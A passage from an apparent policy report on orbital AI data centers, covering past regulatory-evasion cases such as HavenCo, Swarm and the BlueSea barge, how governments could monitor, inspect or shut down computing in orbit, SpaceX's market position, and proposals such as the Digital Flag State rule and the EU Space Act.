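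Hosting on Sealand cost about ten times as much as on land, and few customers had a reason to pay that. A company that kept its records there still had offices and managers elsewhere, so a court could order it to hand over the records. Gambling sites had to set up a company in each country where they took payments, and usually rented servers there too. Criminals could rent ordinary servers with stolen credit cards. Other customers could often find a country where their material was legal. The Tibetan government in exile, for example, was once a HavenCo client but later used a host in Arkansas.

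HavenCo also had trouble with its own host. In 2002 its co-founder Ryan Lackey wanted to accept a customer who planned to stream films from DVDs. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against Sealand. The family took over the company later that year. Lackey says the family broke the takeover agreement within days and locked him out, which the family disputes. Sealand had no independent court to hear his complaint, and Grimmelmann concludes that HavenCo failed because of too little law rather than too much. A developer that registered satellites in a small permissive state would probably have real courts there, but larger countries could put the kind of pressure on its host that the Bates family feared.

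No government ever shut HavenCo down, so its history shows less about enforcement than about how few customers will pay for legal evasion alone. Orbital data centers might not have that problem. Companies want them mostly for their power supply, so they could exist even if nobody paid extra for legal protection, and a developer could use its own satellites without any outside customers. In 2000, Lackey predicted that HavenCo would have servers on the Moon and on satellites within ten years.

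### Swarm's four satellites

Swarm wanted to connect remote devices through very small, cheap satellites. In April 2017 it asked the FCC for permission to fly four, each 10 by 10 by 2.8 cm. The FCC refused in December because it thought objects that small would be hard to track and might hit other satellites. An Indian rocket launched them anyway on 12 January 2018. Spaceflight, the Seattle company that arranged the launch, did not know about the refusal, according to Cosmic Log's *How a satellite snafu led to a new launch policy* (2018).

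The launch documents didn't name the satellites' operator, but their description matched Swarm's application to the FCC (*Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says*). The FCC was slow to make the connection. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2019) notes that four days before the launch, Swarm applied to fly a different set of satellites, and that the FCC approved this application in February. On 7 March, 54 days after the launch, an FCC official emailed Swarm that the agency had suspended the approval (Serafini, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, 2018). The FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018) states that Swarm admitted the launch only after the agency had discovered it, but does not explain how the agency discovered it.

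From then on the FCC had many ways to pressure the company. Swarm was based in California, had contacted the satellites from ground stations in Georgia, and needed the FCC's permission for its next launch. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home* reports that the satellites stayed silent during the investigation, and that Swarm asked to switch them on for a few two-second transmissions a day. The company missed a launch while it waited, and it was telling the FCC at the time that it urgently needed to show investors a working network.

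Swarm settled in December 2018. It admitted breaking the law, paid the $900,000 and accepted a five-year compliance plan. For three years, it also had to send reports to the FCC before its launches (Fortune, 2018).

India's role in the launch did not protect Swarm from US regulation. Just Security's *Rogue Satellites Launched Into Outer Space* argues that the United States was still the right state to supervise the company under the Outer Space Treaty, and notes that the FCC was doing so. An American AI developer that launched chips on a foreign rocket without permission would be in much the same position.

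But the FCC's punishment did not undo the launch. The agency had refused permission because of the collision risk, and it had no way to bring the satellites down. Swarm told the FCC that the US military had tracked all four without a gap, and if so, the harm was smaller than it had feared. The harm might be greater if a developer used satellites to run a banned model, and a fine eleven months later would not reverse anything the model had done in the meantime.

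The penalty was also light. *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly* says it was probably too small to deter others, although the bad publicity might. His colleagues had already rejected the figure FCC staff first negotiated and asked for more. The violation didn't end Swarm's business either. The FCC chose not to hold a hearing on whether the company was fit to hold licences, and in 2021 SpaceX agreed to buy Swarm and its licences, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX Buys Out Satellite IoT Startup Swarm Technologies* (2021).

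The case probably affected launch companies more. In April 2018 the FCC advised them to be ready to take unauthorised satellites off their rockets, as *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* reports. Spaceflight's president said his company would "without question" never again put an unlicensed satellite on a rocket. Checking for authorisation before launch prevents the violation, rather than punishing it afterwards with a fine.

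The FCC has since penalised other satellite operators. In a 2023 settlement, the television company DISH paid $150,000 for failing to dispose of an old satellite properly (FCC, 2023). DISH and Swarm both had American businesses to protect, so neither case shows what the FCC could do to a company with no staff, ground stations or customers in the United States.

### Companies that sell a legal location

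Some ventures have promoted being in space as a legal advantage. Asgardia, a self-declared space nation founded by the Russian businessman Igor Ashurbeyli, put a small satellite carrying its members' files into orbit in 2017. No country recognises Asgardia as a state, so it can't be a state of registry under the space treaties. An American rocket launched the satellite from Virginia, which made the United States a launching state.

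Cloud Constellation, a Los Angeles company, planned a ring of satellites called SpaceBelt that would store customers' data and move it without sending it over the public internet or through other countries. The company chose a manufacturer but appears never to have launched a satellite.

Lonestar Data Holdings, a Florida company that wants to keep backup copies of important data on the Moon, has got further. In February 2024 it sent sample data to and from a lander on its way there, according to Space Florida's *Florida Leads Successful Test Flight Sending Data to the Moon for Storage* (2024). Its founder, Chris Stott, told Connectivity Business that one customer had bought all five petabytes (five million gigabytes) of storage in a planned data center. In May 2026 Lonestar was still developing its lunar data centers and had agreed to study the idea with NASA's Ames Research Center, as Military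 & Aerospace Electronics' *Lonestar, NASA Ames to study resilient lunar data and communications infrastructure* reports.

Lonestar advertises "data sovereignty", which roughly means that customers know whose law applies to their data and can keep other governments away from it. Stott has argued that national jurisdiction would apply inside the "safety zones" described in the Artemis Accords, an American-led agreement on lunar exploration. This is doubtful, because operators in these zones notify each other and coordinate to avoid interference, but no country gains territory on the Moon. The state that registered the lander would have jurisdiction over the hardware anyway. A storage contract could name the law that governs disputes between Lonestar and a customer, but it couldn't cancel the powers of that state or of the customer's own government.

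The customers Lonestar describes don't seem to want to escape the law. In Fierce Network's *The moon is next frontier for data center cowboys*, an executive at a partner company says that American states like the idea because "Florida doesn't want to go ask Montana for their data back." Such a state wants its own law to apply to its data wherever the data is stored. Even HavenCo's customers, Lackey said in 2002, wanted "a different set of laws they can comply with". If orbital data centers attract similar customers, operators will have a commercial reason to make their legal position clear.

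### The BlueSea barge

In autumn 2023, in the week of President Biden's executive order on AI, a company called Del Complex announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster. The plan was for a solar-powered barge with its own security force to carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips into international waters, where developers could train AI models free of regulation. The post announcing it had over 2.2 million views. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* and TechRadar both reported the plan as real.

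Vice's *Is a Rogue AI Company Training Powerful AI on a Barge* found that the company, Del Complex, was not doing so. Del Complex called itself an "alternate reality corporation" and sold digital collectibles and clothing. It had links to the artist Sterling Crispin, who answered questions in character.

The barge's power needs should have raised doubts earlier. Data Center Dynamics put its demand at about 100 megawatts, far more than solar panels on a barge could supply. That figure is too high, because it matches 10,000 servers with eight chips each, while the $300 million price in the same article matches 10,000 single chips. But even 10,000 chips and their servers would need about 13 megawatts, which would take roughly 20 hectares of panels at a sunny site. Del Complex later added gas turbines to the design, which would have needed regular fuel deliveries.

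The legal plan was no better. The executive order put the reporting duty on companies, so an American developer would also have had to report a large training run at sea. Shipping the chips out of the country would also have counted as an export, whereas launching them into orbit does not. BlueSea is therefore evidence only that many people found the idea believable, and nobody appears to have tried to build it.

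### Why flags of convenience have lasted at sea

One failed hosting business, one penalised start-up and a few storage ventures are too few cases to show how often an attempt at evasion would succeed. They are also a biased sample, since a company that evaded the rules unnoticed would not be in the news. None of them had the money or political support of a large AI developer.

Shipping has a much longer record of evasion, going back a century. In the 1920s American owners moved passenger ships to Panama's register so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, although few of the owners are based there. The law of the sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define one.

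An orbital data center would find some of this harder to copy.

| | Merchant ship | Orbital data center |
|---|---|---|
| Starting out | Many shipyards in many countries | Few launch companies, and only one new rocket likely to be cheap enough soon |
| Changing flag | The owner can move to another register | Only a launching state can be the state of registry |
| Doing business | Needs ports, but can avoid strict ones | Needs ground stations, but can avoid strict countries |
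| Hiding | Can switch off its transponder or change its name | Public catalogues list most satellites' orbits |
| Inspection | Officials can board it in port | Officials can see the hardware only before launch |

The small number of launch companies is the most important difference. If one yard refuses a shipowner, the shipowner can go to another, but an AI developer that SpaceX refused would have no cheap way to reach orbit. Governments will lose some of this advantage if other companies or countries build comparable rockets. It also does little to restrain SpaceX, which can launch its own satellites and needs only the government's permission.

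Ground stations and public tracking matter less for orbital data centers than they did for Swarm. Swarm's satellites were useless without stations in the United States, but a larger operator could send data by laser to a station in a friendly country. Tracking can show where a satellite is, but not which AI model it is running.

Ships are easier to inspect than orbital data centers because they come into port. Port authorities check foreign ships and detain unsafe ones, which has partly made up for weak oversight by flag states.

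Registration can also bring strict rules. The D.C. Bar notes that European guidelines apply the GDPR to ships registered in EU countries. The case for applying it to satellites is weaker because nobody works on board.

Flags of convenience have lasted partly because powerful countries tolerate them. Those countries could turn the ships away from their ports, but their importers benefit from cheap transport. Governments could come to tolerate orbital computing in the same way. The FCC held up the business of a start-up with four tiny satellites, but any American agency would find it harder to do that to SpaceX, which the government relies on to reach orbit.

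## What governments can see, inspect and stop in orbit

Governments can estimate a company's computing capacity more easily in orbit than on the ground, because anyone can count satellites and measure their solar panels. They have fewer ways to check what the computers are doing, because nobody can send an inspector after launch. A government can stop the computers quickly if the operator obeys an order to shut them down. If the operator refuses, the government's main options are slow or could damage other satellites.

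### Counting chips from the outside

The US Space Force publishes the orbits of most satellites, and amateur astronomers track many of the secret ones. A satellite 70 metres wide, like AI1, would be easy to detect. Radars on the ground and cameras on other satellites can measure the outline of an object that large. Since the solar array supplies all the satellite's power, the array's area limits how much electricity the chips can use.

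Forethought's figures for the array on a Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, show how the estimate works:

1. At 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre, the 257-square-metre array receives about 350 kilowatts.
2. The cells turn 20% of this into electricity, which is 70 kilowatts.
3. Gaps between the cells, wiring and heat reduce the output to 72% of that, or about 50 kilowatts.
4. A recent accelerator (an AI chip of the type Nvidia sells) draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so the array could power 36 of them.

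The true number could be quite different. Forethought derived the 72% from the array's known output, but an observer of an unfamiliar satellite would have to guess that percentage. If the same array produced 250 watts per square metre, as AI1's panels do, it would supply 64 kilowatts, enough for 46 accelerators.

The equipment around the accelerators also uses power. A 140-kilowatt GB300 rack holds 72 accelerators, or about 1.9 kilowatts for each, which lowers the estimate from 36 accelerators to 26. With the wear Forethought assumes, the array could run only 17 after five years. An operator could also install more chips and run them slowly, so the area of the array is a better guide to total power than to the number of chips.

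Even a rough estimate would be useful for a whole fleet. A foreign government that counted 1,000 AI1 satellites would know, without asking SpaceX or the United States, that SpaceX had around 120 megawatts of computing in orbit. It could also watch the fleet grow with each launch. For a data center on the ground, it would have to judge from photographs how much of the building was in use.

Governments could also use estimates like this to check what operators announce. NSDPI cites a Chinese report that each satellite in the Three-Body constellation will perform over 700 trillion operations per second. All 2,800 planned satellites would together perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, a fiftieth of the reporting threshold for computing clusters in the revoked American order. If the satellites had much larger solar arrays than that much computing requires, other governments would have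 reason to doubt the figure.

Observers can't see which chips are inside a satellite. SpaceX designed AI1 to take any vendor's chips, so two satellites that look the same could have very different processors. The radiator's infrared glow might show whether the chips are busy, but not which model they are running or for whom.

A fleet's layout gives some indication of its purpose. Satellites a few hundred metres apart could have links fast enough for training, while satellites thousands of kilometres apart are probably doing inference. But a tight cluster could also be doing inference with a model too big for one satellite, so its layout would not prove that it was training.

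The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants operators to publish more about their fleets, including how well the satellites can manoeuvre and which ground stations they depend on. This would help prevent collisions and misunderstandings. An AI regulator would learn little from these disclosures, because they do not cover the chips on board or what they compute.

### Inspection without a visit

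An orbital data center is easiest to inspect before launch. SpaceX plans to build its AI satellites at one factory in Bastrop, Texas, so American inspectors could count chips and record serial numbers in one place. They could then seal the computing modules and check the seals at the launch pad.

SpaceX's licence deadlines imply launching about 365 satellites a day from 2035 to 2038, but inspectors would not have to open every one. If 1% of the satellites contained undeclared chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. The sample would not have to grow with the fleet, although finding rarer violations would take a larger one.

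Inspection before launch cannot show what a satellite will do later. Forethought suggests launching satellites "empty" and sending the model up over an encrypted link, which would protect the model from theft on the ground but also leave inspectors at the launch pad with nothing to examine. Inspection also requires access to the factory. American officials have no right to enter a Chinese satellite factory, and the United States would probably be reluctant to let Chinese officials into the one in Bastrop.

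Attestation could partly replace later visits. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with the key. An inspector can use the matching public key to confirm that the fingerprint came from a genuine chip and that nobody altered it, even if it travelled over the operator's own network.

Some AI chips can already sign reports about their basic software, but these reports don't show how much computing a customer has done or whether a model is dangerous. Chips would also need reliable meters, which nobody has yet built to the required standard. Inspectors would also have to trust the manufacturer, because anyone with a copy of the secret signing key could forge reports.

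Orbit makes it harder to steal a key from a chip, because that often requires physical access, which even the owner loses at launch. But chips that send no reports are easier to hide in orbit. If 9% of chips fail each year, 1,000 satellites with 72 chips each would lose about 6,500 chips in the first year. The operator could claim that a few thousand more had failed and use them in secret. An inspector could ask to see the broken chips if they were on the ground, but in orbit could only look for signs that the satellites were using too much power, and could easily miss a small discrepancy.

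A robotic spacecraft could get a closer look. NSDPI writes that China's Shijian-21 docked with another satellite and moved it to a different orbit, and that the United States lacks this ability. But the American company Northrop Grumman docked with a commercial satellite and moved it in 2020. According to Forethought, China, Russia and the United States are all developing vehicles that can approach satellites to inspect or disable them.

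A robot could photograph the panels and radiators and perhaps turn the satellite away from the Sun, but it probably couldn't read the data on the chips. Forethought expects operators to leave out docking ports, external data connections and removable storage, which would keep out both spies and legitimate inspectors. An operator could also divide its data among many satellites, as NSDPI suggests, so inspecting one would reveal only part of it. And the owner might mistake an uninvited inspection for an attack, since the same vehicle could do either.

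### Where a government could stop the computers

A government that wants to stop an orbital data center can act at six main points.

| Point of control | What a government could do | How soon computing would stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Block sales of new chips | Over several years | Chips in orbit keep running |
| Launch | Refuse or suspend launch licences | Over several years | Satellites in orbit keep running |
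| Ground stations | Close those in its territory | Within hours for customers who depend on them | Traffic can move to another country |
| Command links | Make the operator send a shutdown command | Within minutes | The operator has to cooperate or give up its control codes |
| Licence | Withdraw permission to use radio frequencies | After legal proceedings | Covers only operators that need the licence |
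| The company's people | Order, fine or prosecute them | As soon as they obey | They may be in another country |

Blocking chips or launches is slow, but it works better against data centers in orbit than against those on the ground because nobody can repair the satellites. After five years, 38% of the chips would have failed at Forethought's failure rate, and most of the satellites would be near the end of their design life. A government that could wait that long and stop replacements would not need to reach the satellites already in orbit.

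The FAA has already used its power over launches. In its share prospectus, SpaceX (2026) says that the FAA required an investigation after several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, and that SpaceX could not fly again until the agency approved its corrections. SpaceX also says that Starship needed a waiver from FAA rules to return to its launch site from orbit. Refusing the waiver would prevent full reuse, which SpaceX says its AI satellites need to be "economically compelling" at scale. But the FAA uses these powers to protect public safety, and it might need a new law to use them against a satellite because of the AI model it carries.

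American companies need FCC approval for the radio frequencies their satellites use, but foreign companies need it only if they want to serve the United States by radio.

Governments will have less control over a fleet linked by lasers than they had over satellites that relied on ground stations. A satellite in low orbit passes over a station for only about ten minutes at a time, so an operator that wants frequent contact needs stations in many countries. NSDPI reports that China has negotiated 26 space agreements to set up 18 tracking and command stations in other countries. Each host country can close the station on its territory.

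A satellite over the Pacific can use lasers to relay its data through other satellites to one above an open ground station. If Germany closed its stations, the traffic could come down in Poland, and if the whole European Union closed its stations, the traffic could come down in Morocco. The operator would have less capacity and more delay, but governments would have to close nearly all the stations to cut off the fleet. Small laser receivers on the ground might also be harder to find than large radio antennas.

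Cutting the links would disrupt inference sooner than training. A chatbot is useless once its customers can't reach it, but a training run could continue for weeks if the operator had loaded the data in advance. NSDPI suggests sending the results to Earth in a physical shuttle. That would avoid the ground stations, although landing in the United States would need an FAA licence.

The operator's staff are therefore the most useful point of control. SpaceX still runs its satellites from Earth, and its prospectus acknowledges that an outage at a data center or ground station could affect its command of them. A court could order the people in charge to shut the satellites down and jail them for contempt if they refused. It could do the same for a data center in Texas, where the police could also cut off the electricity.

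### Stealing models and destroying satellites

Forethought concludes that the weights of an AI model would be harder to steal in orbit, but the computers running it would be easier to destroy. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they are all a thief needs to run a copy.

The research organisation RAND's highest security level for AI model weights is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by a major state. No existing data center meets it, and a task force on the standard estimates that reaching it will take at least five years and substantial government support. RAND has also listed ways to steal weights, and Forethought notes that insiders and intruders with physical access are among the hardest to stop. A satellite has no technicians or visitors, and nobody can plug a device into it.

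That protection depends on security on the ground. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of Viasat's internet modems across Europe through a weakness in its ground network, without hacking a satellite. Insiders at mission control or the satellite factory could also be a security threat.

Forethought's conclusion also depends on where the developer keeps other copies of the model. If the developer trained it in Texas, a thief could steal the weights there instead of from the satellite. Orbit would protect the weights much better if the developer trained the model in space and never sent it to Earth, but Forethought expects training to stay mostly on the ground. For now, the security advantage applies mainly to the copies that answer customers' requests.

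Jamming can interfere with a satellite without damaging it. Russia jammed Starlink in Ukraine in 2022, and SpaceX largely overcame this with software that switched frequencies. In 2026 Iran combined jamming on several radio bands with false GPS signals, which caused Starlink users to lose more than 80% of their data. SpaceX cut the loss to around 10% in some areas but did not fully restore the service.

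These cases show that a state can disrupt a satellite service within a region. They are weaker evidence that it could shut down an orbital data center, which could send its results by laser to a station thousands of kilometres from the jammer. NSDPI adds that an operator can immediately detect interference with a narrow laser beam and switch the beam off. A government would have a better chance of blocking access for users in its own territory.

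Missiles can destroy a satellite, but Forethought estimates that each missile costs tens of millions of dollars, against a few million for the satellite. AI satellites would be more expensive than today's Starlinks because of their chips. Forethought's totals for a gigawatt imply that one AI1 would cost about $4 million to $6 million, including launch and spares, so the attacker would still spend more than the defender. Destroying a gigawatt of AI1s one by one would take more than 8,000 missiles. At $20 million each, the missiles would cost over $160 billion, several times the price of the fleet.

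An attacker could instead try to destroy many satellites at once. Forethought warns that a reckless state with few satellites of its own could release debris into a crowded orbit. SpaceX tells investors that a cyberattack or other hostile act could set off a chain of collisions and make its orbits unusable for a long time. A nuclear explosion could disable satellites over a wide area, but it would harm every country's satellites and probably provoke retaliation.

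Microwave weapons would be more selective. The US Defense Intelligence Agency believes China is developing some that could disable a satellite's electronics without creating debris. Forethought thinks the defender still has the advantage, since an attacker has to manoeuvre close to each satellite while the defender launches replacements in batches. One Starship could carry 70 to 90 AI1s. But the defender keeps this advantage only if its factory and launch sites survive, and SpaceX has only a few of them. A single large station like Starcloud's would also be more vulnerable than a fleet of satellites, because an attacker would have to reach only one target.

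The ability to destroy satellites is a poor substitute for inspection in AI governance. Few states have suitable weapons, and a government that used them to stop a forbidden training run could also wreck its own satellites. In 2022 the United States pledged not to test missiles that destroy satellites, but Forethought describes wider arms control talks as mostly deadlocked. The threat of attack might still deter some operators, especially because destroying a satellite with nobody on board might seem more acceptable than bombing a data center.

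### The risk of becoming a military target

According to the Lowy Institute, drones attacked data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel. Drones could not reach data centers in orbit, but the weapons that states are developing against each other's satellites could.

The laws of war generally protect civilian property, but an enemy may attack a computer that makes an effective contribution to military action if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The same satellite could answer a student's question and analyse a battlefield image within a minute. Since an enemy can't see what the chips are doing, it might assume the whole fleet was helping the other side. The Lowy Institute wants governments to settle the wartime status of orbital data centers before companies launch them. Settling it would help only if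 the enemy could tell the civilian satellites from the military ones.

NSDPI sees China's Three-Body constellation mainly as a military and intelligence project. It notes that China uses only 20 to 30% of its data center capacity on the ground, so it has little need to go to orbit for more space or power. This low usage suggests a military purpose but doesn't prove one, because processing images on the satellite that took them also has civilian uses, such as spotting fires.

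SpaceX has similar problems with how other countries see it. Its prospectus warns that foreign governments or armed groups could retaliate because people use its satellites to communicate in war zones. The company also says it could put off foreign customers because it "may be perceived as closely aligned with the U.S. government or military", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). An attack on its AI satellites could hurt countries that had no part in the conflict, since debris might damage weather and navigation satellites for years. The Lowy Institute adds that the victim might mistake such an attack for the start of a wider one on its space systems.

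### One company with the rockets, satellites and AI

The Miami Herald reports that SpaceX launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit in 2025. SpaceX also runs the largest satellite network and develops the Grok AI models. Forethought expects it to be the only company with cheap heavy launches for several years once Starship is fully reusable. China does not expect to fly its comparable rocket, the Long March 9, until 2030 at the earliest. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes, less than a third of Starship's load, and the company has shelved work on a reusable upper stage.

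This concentration would make oversight simpler in some ways. American regulators could get information about most of the world's orbital computing from one company, and one order could stop new launches or shut down the fleet. SpaceX still buys its AI chips from outside suppliers, which gives the government another point of control. But it plans to make chips with Tesla in a joint factory called Terafab. If that succeeds, the same group of companies could make the chips, build the satellites, launch them and train the models, with no outside supplier to notice a violation.

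The US government would also have trouble punishing SpaceX because it depends on the company. About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue comes from the government, so officials could threaten its contracts, but no other company could quickly take over most of its launches. Semafor reports that SpaceX has warned investors it might put its own orbital computing ahead of new government work. Musk controls 85% of the votes and can choose the board, so other shareholders could do little if he resisted a regulator.

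Rival AI developers would be in a weaker position than the government. SpaceX could charge them more for launches, put its own satellites first or refuse to carry theirs. Many would also rely on Starlink to connect their satellites to the ground. A government could try to slow a particular developer by putting pressure on SpaceX, but SpaceX could also slow a competitor without any government's approval.

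SpaceX already rents computing to a competitor on the ground. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia chips, enough to fill about 4,500 satellites with 72 chips each. After the first three months, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended it, Anthropic could look for chips in other companies' data centers. A developer that had turned to SpaceX's satellites because of limits on the ground might not find enough chips there. SpaceX acknowledges in its prospectus that its lead in launches could attract scrutiny under competition law. That would give regulators a reason to examine the terms it offers rivals, even if they had no authority over the AI models.

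## Proposals for keeping orbital computing under law

The United States could adopt most of the useful proposals without waiting for other countries. American companies account for more than 99% of the satellites in the Secure World Foundation's list of planned orbital data centers (Shi and Christensen, *To ODC or not to ODC*, 2026). A rule that bound only American operators would therefore cover nearly everything now planned. The main obstacle is that no US agency has clear authority over what a satellite computes.

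| Proposal | Text that would change | Who could adopt it | Gap it would close | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Flag State rule | Privacy and export rules | The United States for its own law, other countries for theirs | Doubt about which law covers data in orbit | Operators could choose a lenient flag |
| Licence conditions on computing | US space licences, probably after a new law | Congress, the FCC and the FAA | No agency supervises computing in orbit | Foreign operators |
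| EU Space Act | A new EU regulation | The European Parliament and EU governments | Uneven rules for satellites that serve the EU | What AI models do |
| UN guidelines or radio rules | UN guidelines, or the treaty on radio use | Member states | No shared rules for orbital computing | Enforcement |
| Rules by operator and chip | Definitions in AI laws and treaties | Legislatures and treaty members | Rules that cover only sites on the ground | Countries that stay out |
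| Functional neutrality | International law | UN members | The same gap, plus the lack of inspections | Who would enforce it |
| Public register | Licence rules and satellite registers | Any state that registers satellites | No official list of computing satellites | What the satellites compute |
| Legal checks in scheduling software | None | Operators | Jobs that move to a satellite where the law forbids them | Dishonest operators |

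### The Digital Flag State rule

Joseph Yaffe, chief legal officer of the space company Aetherflux, proposed this rule in Bloomberg Law in February 2026. It borrows the idea of a flag state from the law of the sea. The rule has three parts:

- A satellite licensed in the United States counts as American soil for privacy and export law.
- National data laws apply only at ground stations, which act as customs gates. Between them, data is subject only to the law of the satellite's flag state.
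- Passing over a country does not bring the data under that country's law.

To qualify, an operator would have to use signed reports from the hardware to prove that nobody had tampered with it. The operator would also need security controls that kept foreigners out.

Yaffe gives the example of an American bank that sends a fraud-detection model to a satellite, which passes over a country under US sanctions twenty minutes later. A cautious lawyer might treat the overflight as an export. Yaffe warns that making operators comply with "190 different national data laws every 90 minutes" would cripple the industry. Overflight alone gives a country no authority over a satellite, so the danger is smaller than this warning suggests. A written rule would still reassure banks and hospitals. Congress has passed a similar rule for patents, which since 1990 has treated an invention used on an American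 satellite as used in the United States.

The United States could adopt the first part alone, but it couldn't bind Europe to the second. The GDPR would still apply to companies that serve Europeans unless European governments gave up some of their own law.

The ban on foreign access would also be awkward for the industry. SpaceX told the FCC that it wants to provide computing for "billions of users worldwide". If a foreign customer's request counts as foreign access, most commercial satellites would violate the ban.

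A more serious objection is that an operator could choose which country's law applies by choosing where to register its satellites. Suppose every country adopted the rule, and a company put its satellites and ground stations under the jurisdiction of a country with weak privacy law. Europeans' data could reach the ground stations by cable, and only that country's law would cover what happened to the data in orbit. Today the GDPR would also apply there.

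The Registration Convention's limits on who can register a satellite offer some protection. But the first part of Yaffe's proposal depends on where a satellite is licensed, and operators already get radio licences from places such as Gibraltar. A safer version would drop the second part, so that American law applied to American satellites without displacing other countries' laws.

Even that version would do little for AI governance, because it covers only privacy and export law. The FCC treats orbit as outside the United States for environmental review, so operators' satellites would count as American soil only where that helped them. Congress could instead treat American satellites as American soil for AI laws as well, which would settle whether a law that doesn't mention orbit applies there.

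### Conditions in American licences

A government could attach conditions on computing to each satellite's licence, such as requiring the operator to report large training runs or keep a working shutdown command. American agencies don't clearly have that power. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists orbital computing among the new activities that "fall outside of the existing legislative authorities".

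Among existing US controls, the FAA's review of rocket payloads comes closest to covering orbital computing. The agency checks whether a new kind of payload would jeopardise national security, foreign policy or international obligations, so it could object to a satellite before launch. The review gives it little control over the models an operator uploads later. The FCC can set conditions throughout a licence's term, but its expertise and clearest authority are in radio.

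The Commerce Department wants to fill the gap with a voluntary Space Commerce Certification:

1. The operator describes its spacecraft and what they will do. One application can cover many satellites.
2. Other agencies have 30 days to raise concerns, with up to two extensions of 30 days.
3. The department decides within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagree.
4. It approves the mission unless the operator seems unlikely to keep its commitments or the mission threatens national security, international obligations and foreign relations, or safety.

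The department could attach a condition about AI on grounds of national security or public safety. But the agency requesting it would have to show that the risk was "specific and compelling" and that the government had no less restrictive way to address it. For most dangerous models, the government would have a less restrictive option, which is to regulate the developer on the ground.

A voluntary certificate could still become binding through the FCC, which could waive its debris rules for an operator on condition that the operator obtain a certificate and comply with it. Violating the certificate would then also violate the FCC licence. According to the Office of Space Commerce, however, the FCC could enforce only commitments that serve its own legal responsibilities. That would cover a promise to dispose of old satellites but perhaps not one about AI models.

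The Office of Space Commerce chose four companies for a pilot of the scheme in November 2026 and published a draft application form, according to its *Space Commerce Certification* page. Its *SCC "Frequently Asked Questions"* says a pilot certificate would probably contain "recommended best practices", which are weaker than conditions. The law firm Adams and Reese writes in *Cleared for Launch* that the process appears to circumvent the law on how agencies make rules, though companies that want quick approval are unlikely to complain. SpaceX already has its FCC licence and could ignore the certificate.

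Binding conditions on computing would therefore probably need a broader space law. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) notes that several Congresses have failed to agree on one. Shi and Christensen add that leaders of the House Science Committee object to the FCC regulating space safety, but that the House had not moved to give that authority to anyone else.

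In the meantime, Shi and Christensen want the FCC to approve large fleets in phases and without waivers, because small risks add up. Even if operators dispose of 99% of their satellites properly, a fleet of a million leaves 10,000 behind. Phased approval would also suit AI. If Congress gave the FCC the power to ask operators for reports, the agency could approve each batch only after the operator had shown that its reports on the previous one were accurate. The FCC has already approved all one million of SpaceX's Starmind satellites, so phasing would mainly help in regulating SpaceX's rivals.

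Other proposals would make better use of existing agencies. Tokos wants them to form a joint task force to examine companies' technical claims and market power. LaRivee and Petit would extend national security reviews of foreign investment to space companies and their data partnerships. Those reviews would address the influence of foreign shareholders, but the government still wouldn't learn from them what a satellite was computing.

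### The draft EU Space Act

The European Commission proposed the Space Act in June 2025 to replace differing national rules with a common framework, as Nacimiento (2026) explains in *EU Space Act*. The proposal covers safety, resilience (including cybersecurity) and sustainability. An orbital data center could have to meet European standards on collisions, hacking and debris, but the proposal doesn't cover the risks of an AI model. The EU AI Act already covers models on the European market, so the Space Act would mostly add supervision of the satellites.

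The EU Space Act's future is uncertain. In May 2026, national governments still disagreed about its scope and its treatment of satellites with both civilian and military uses, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (May 2026)* (2026). The European Parliament's industry committee backed the Act in November, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU 'Space Act' as orbital congestion doubles in three years* (2026). But SatNews' *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act* (2026) reports that national governments rejected another draft in December.

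The Act could give European regulators more control over American operators. The United States and the EU have no agreement to accept each other's space authorisations, so the Journal of Space Commerce expects American companies that don't want to wait for one to set up in the EU, for example through a subsidiary. Regulators can enforce fines and demands for records much more easily against a local subsidiary than against a company in Texas.

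The final definitions will determine how much of this applies to AI. A satellite image is clearly data from space, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is, if the question came from Paris and the satellite only did the calculation. Governments could settle this while the text can still be changed, and could require operators to declare how much computing power they have in orbit. The Commission is still exploring the subject. According to EU Space, the EU's space website, a Commission official asked at a workshop in May how orbital data centers would affect security and governance, and which problems are best solved in orbit.

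### The UN and the radio treaty

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, coordinates the use of radio frequencies among countries. LaRivee and Petit wrote in August 2026 that the ITU was not yet addressing the governance of data in space. Shi and Christensen point out that its procedures deal with radio interference, so they don't fully cover fleets of orbital data centers that communicate by laser.

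In *From Connectivity to Multi-Orbit Intelligence*, Naser, Tariq and colleagues (2026) propose that radio regulators plan for computing and radio use together. A satellite that processes images on board sends down less data, and at different times, than one that transmits everything, but radio licences do not account for this. Joint planning would give regulators a reason to ask how much computing a satellite does. They would learn about its traffic but not which models it ran, and a fleet that communicated only by laser would still fall outside radio regulation.

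The UN's committee on outer space has a wider remit but decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Its 2019 guidelines on sustainability are voluntary, and any on orbital computing probably would be too. They could still be useful if launching states copied them into the licences they issue. LaRivee and Petit want the State Department to press for international work on space data, but they note that the United States has withdrawn from many of the forums for such work while China has moved quickly to shape their agendas.

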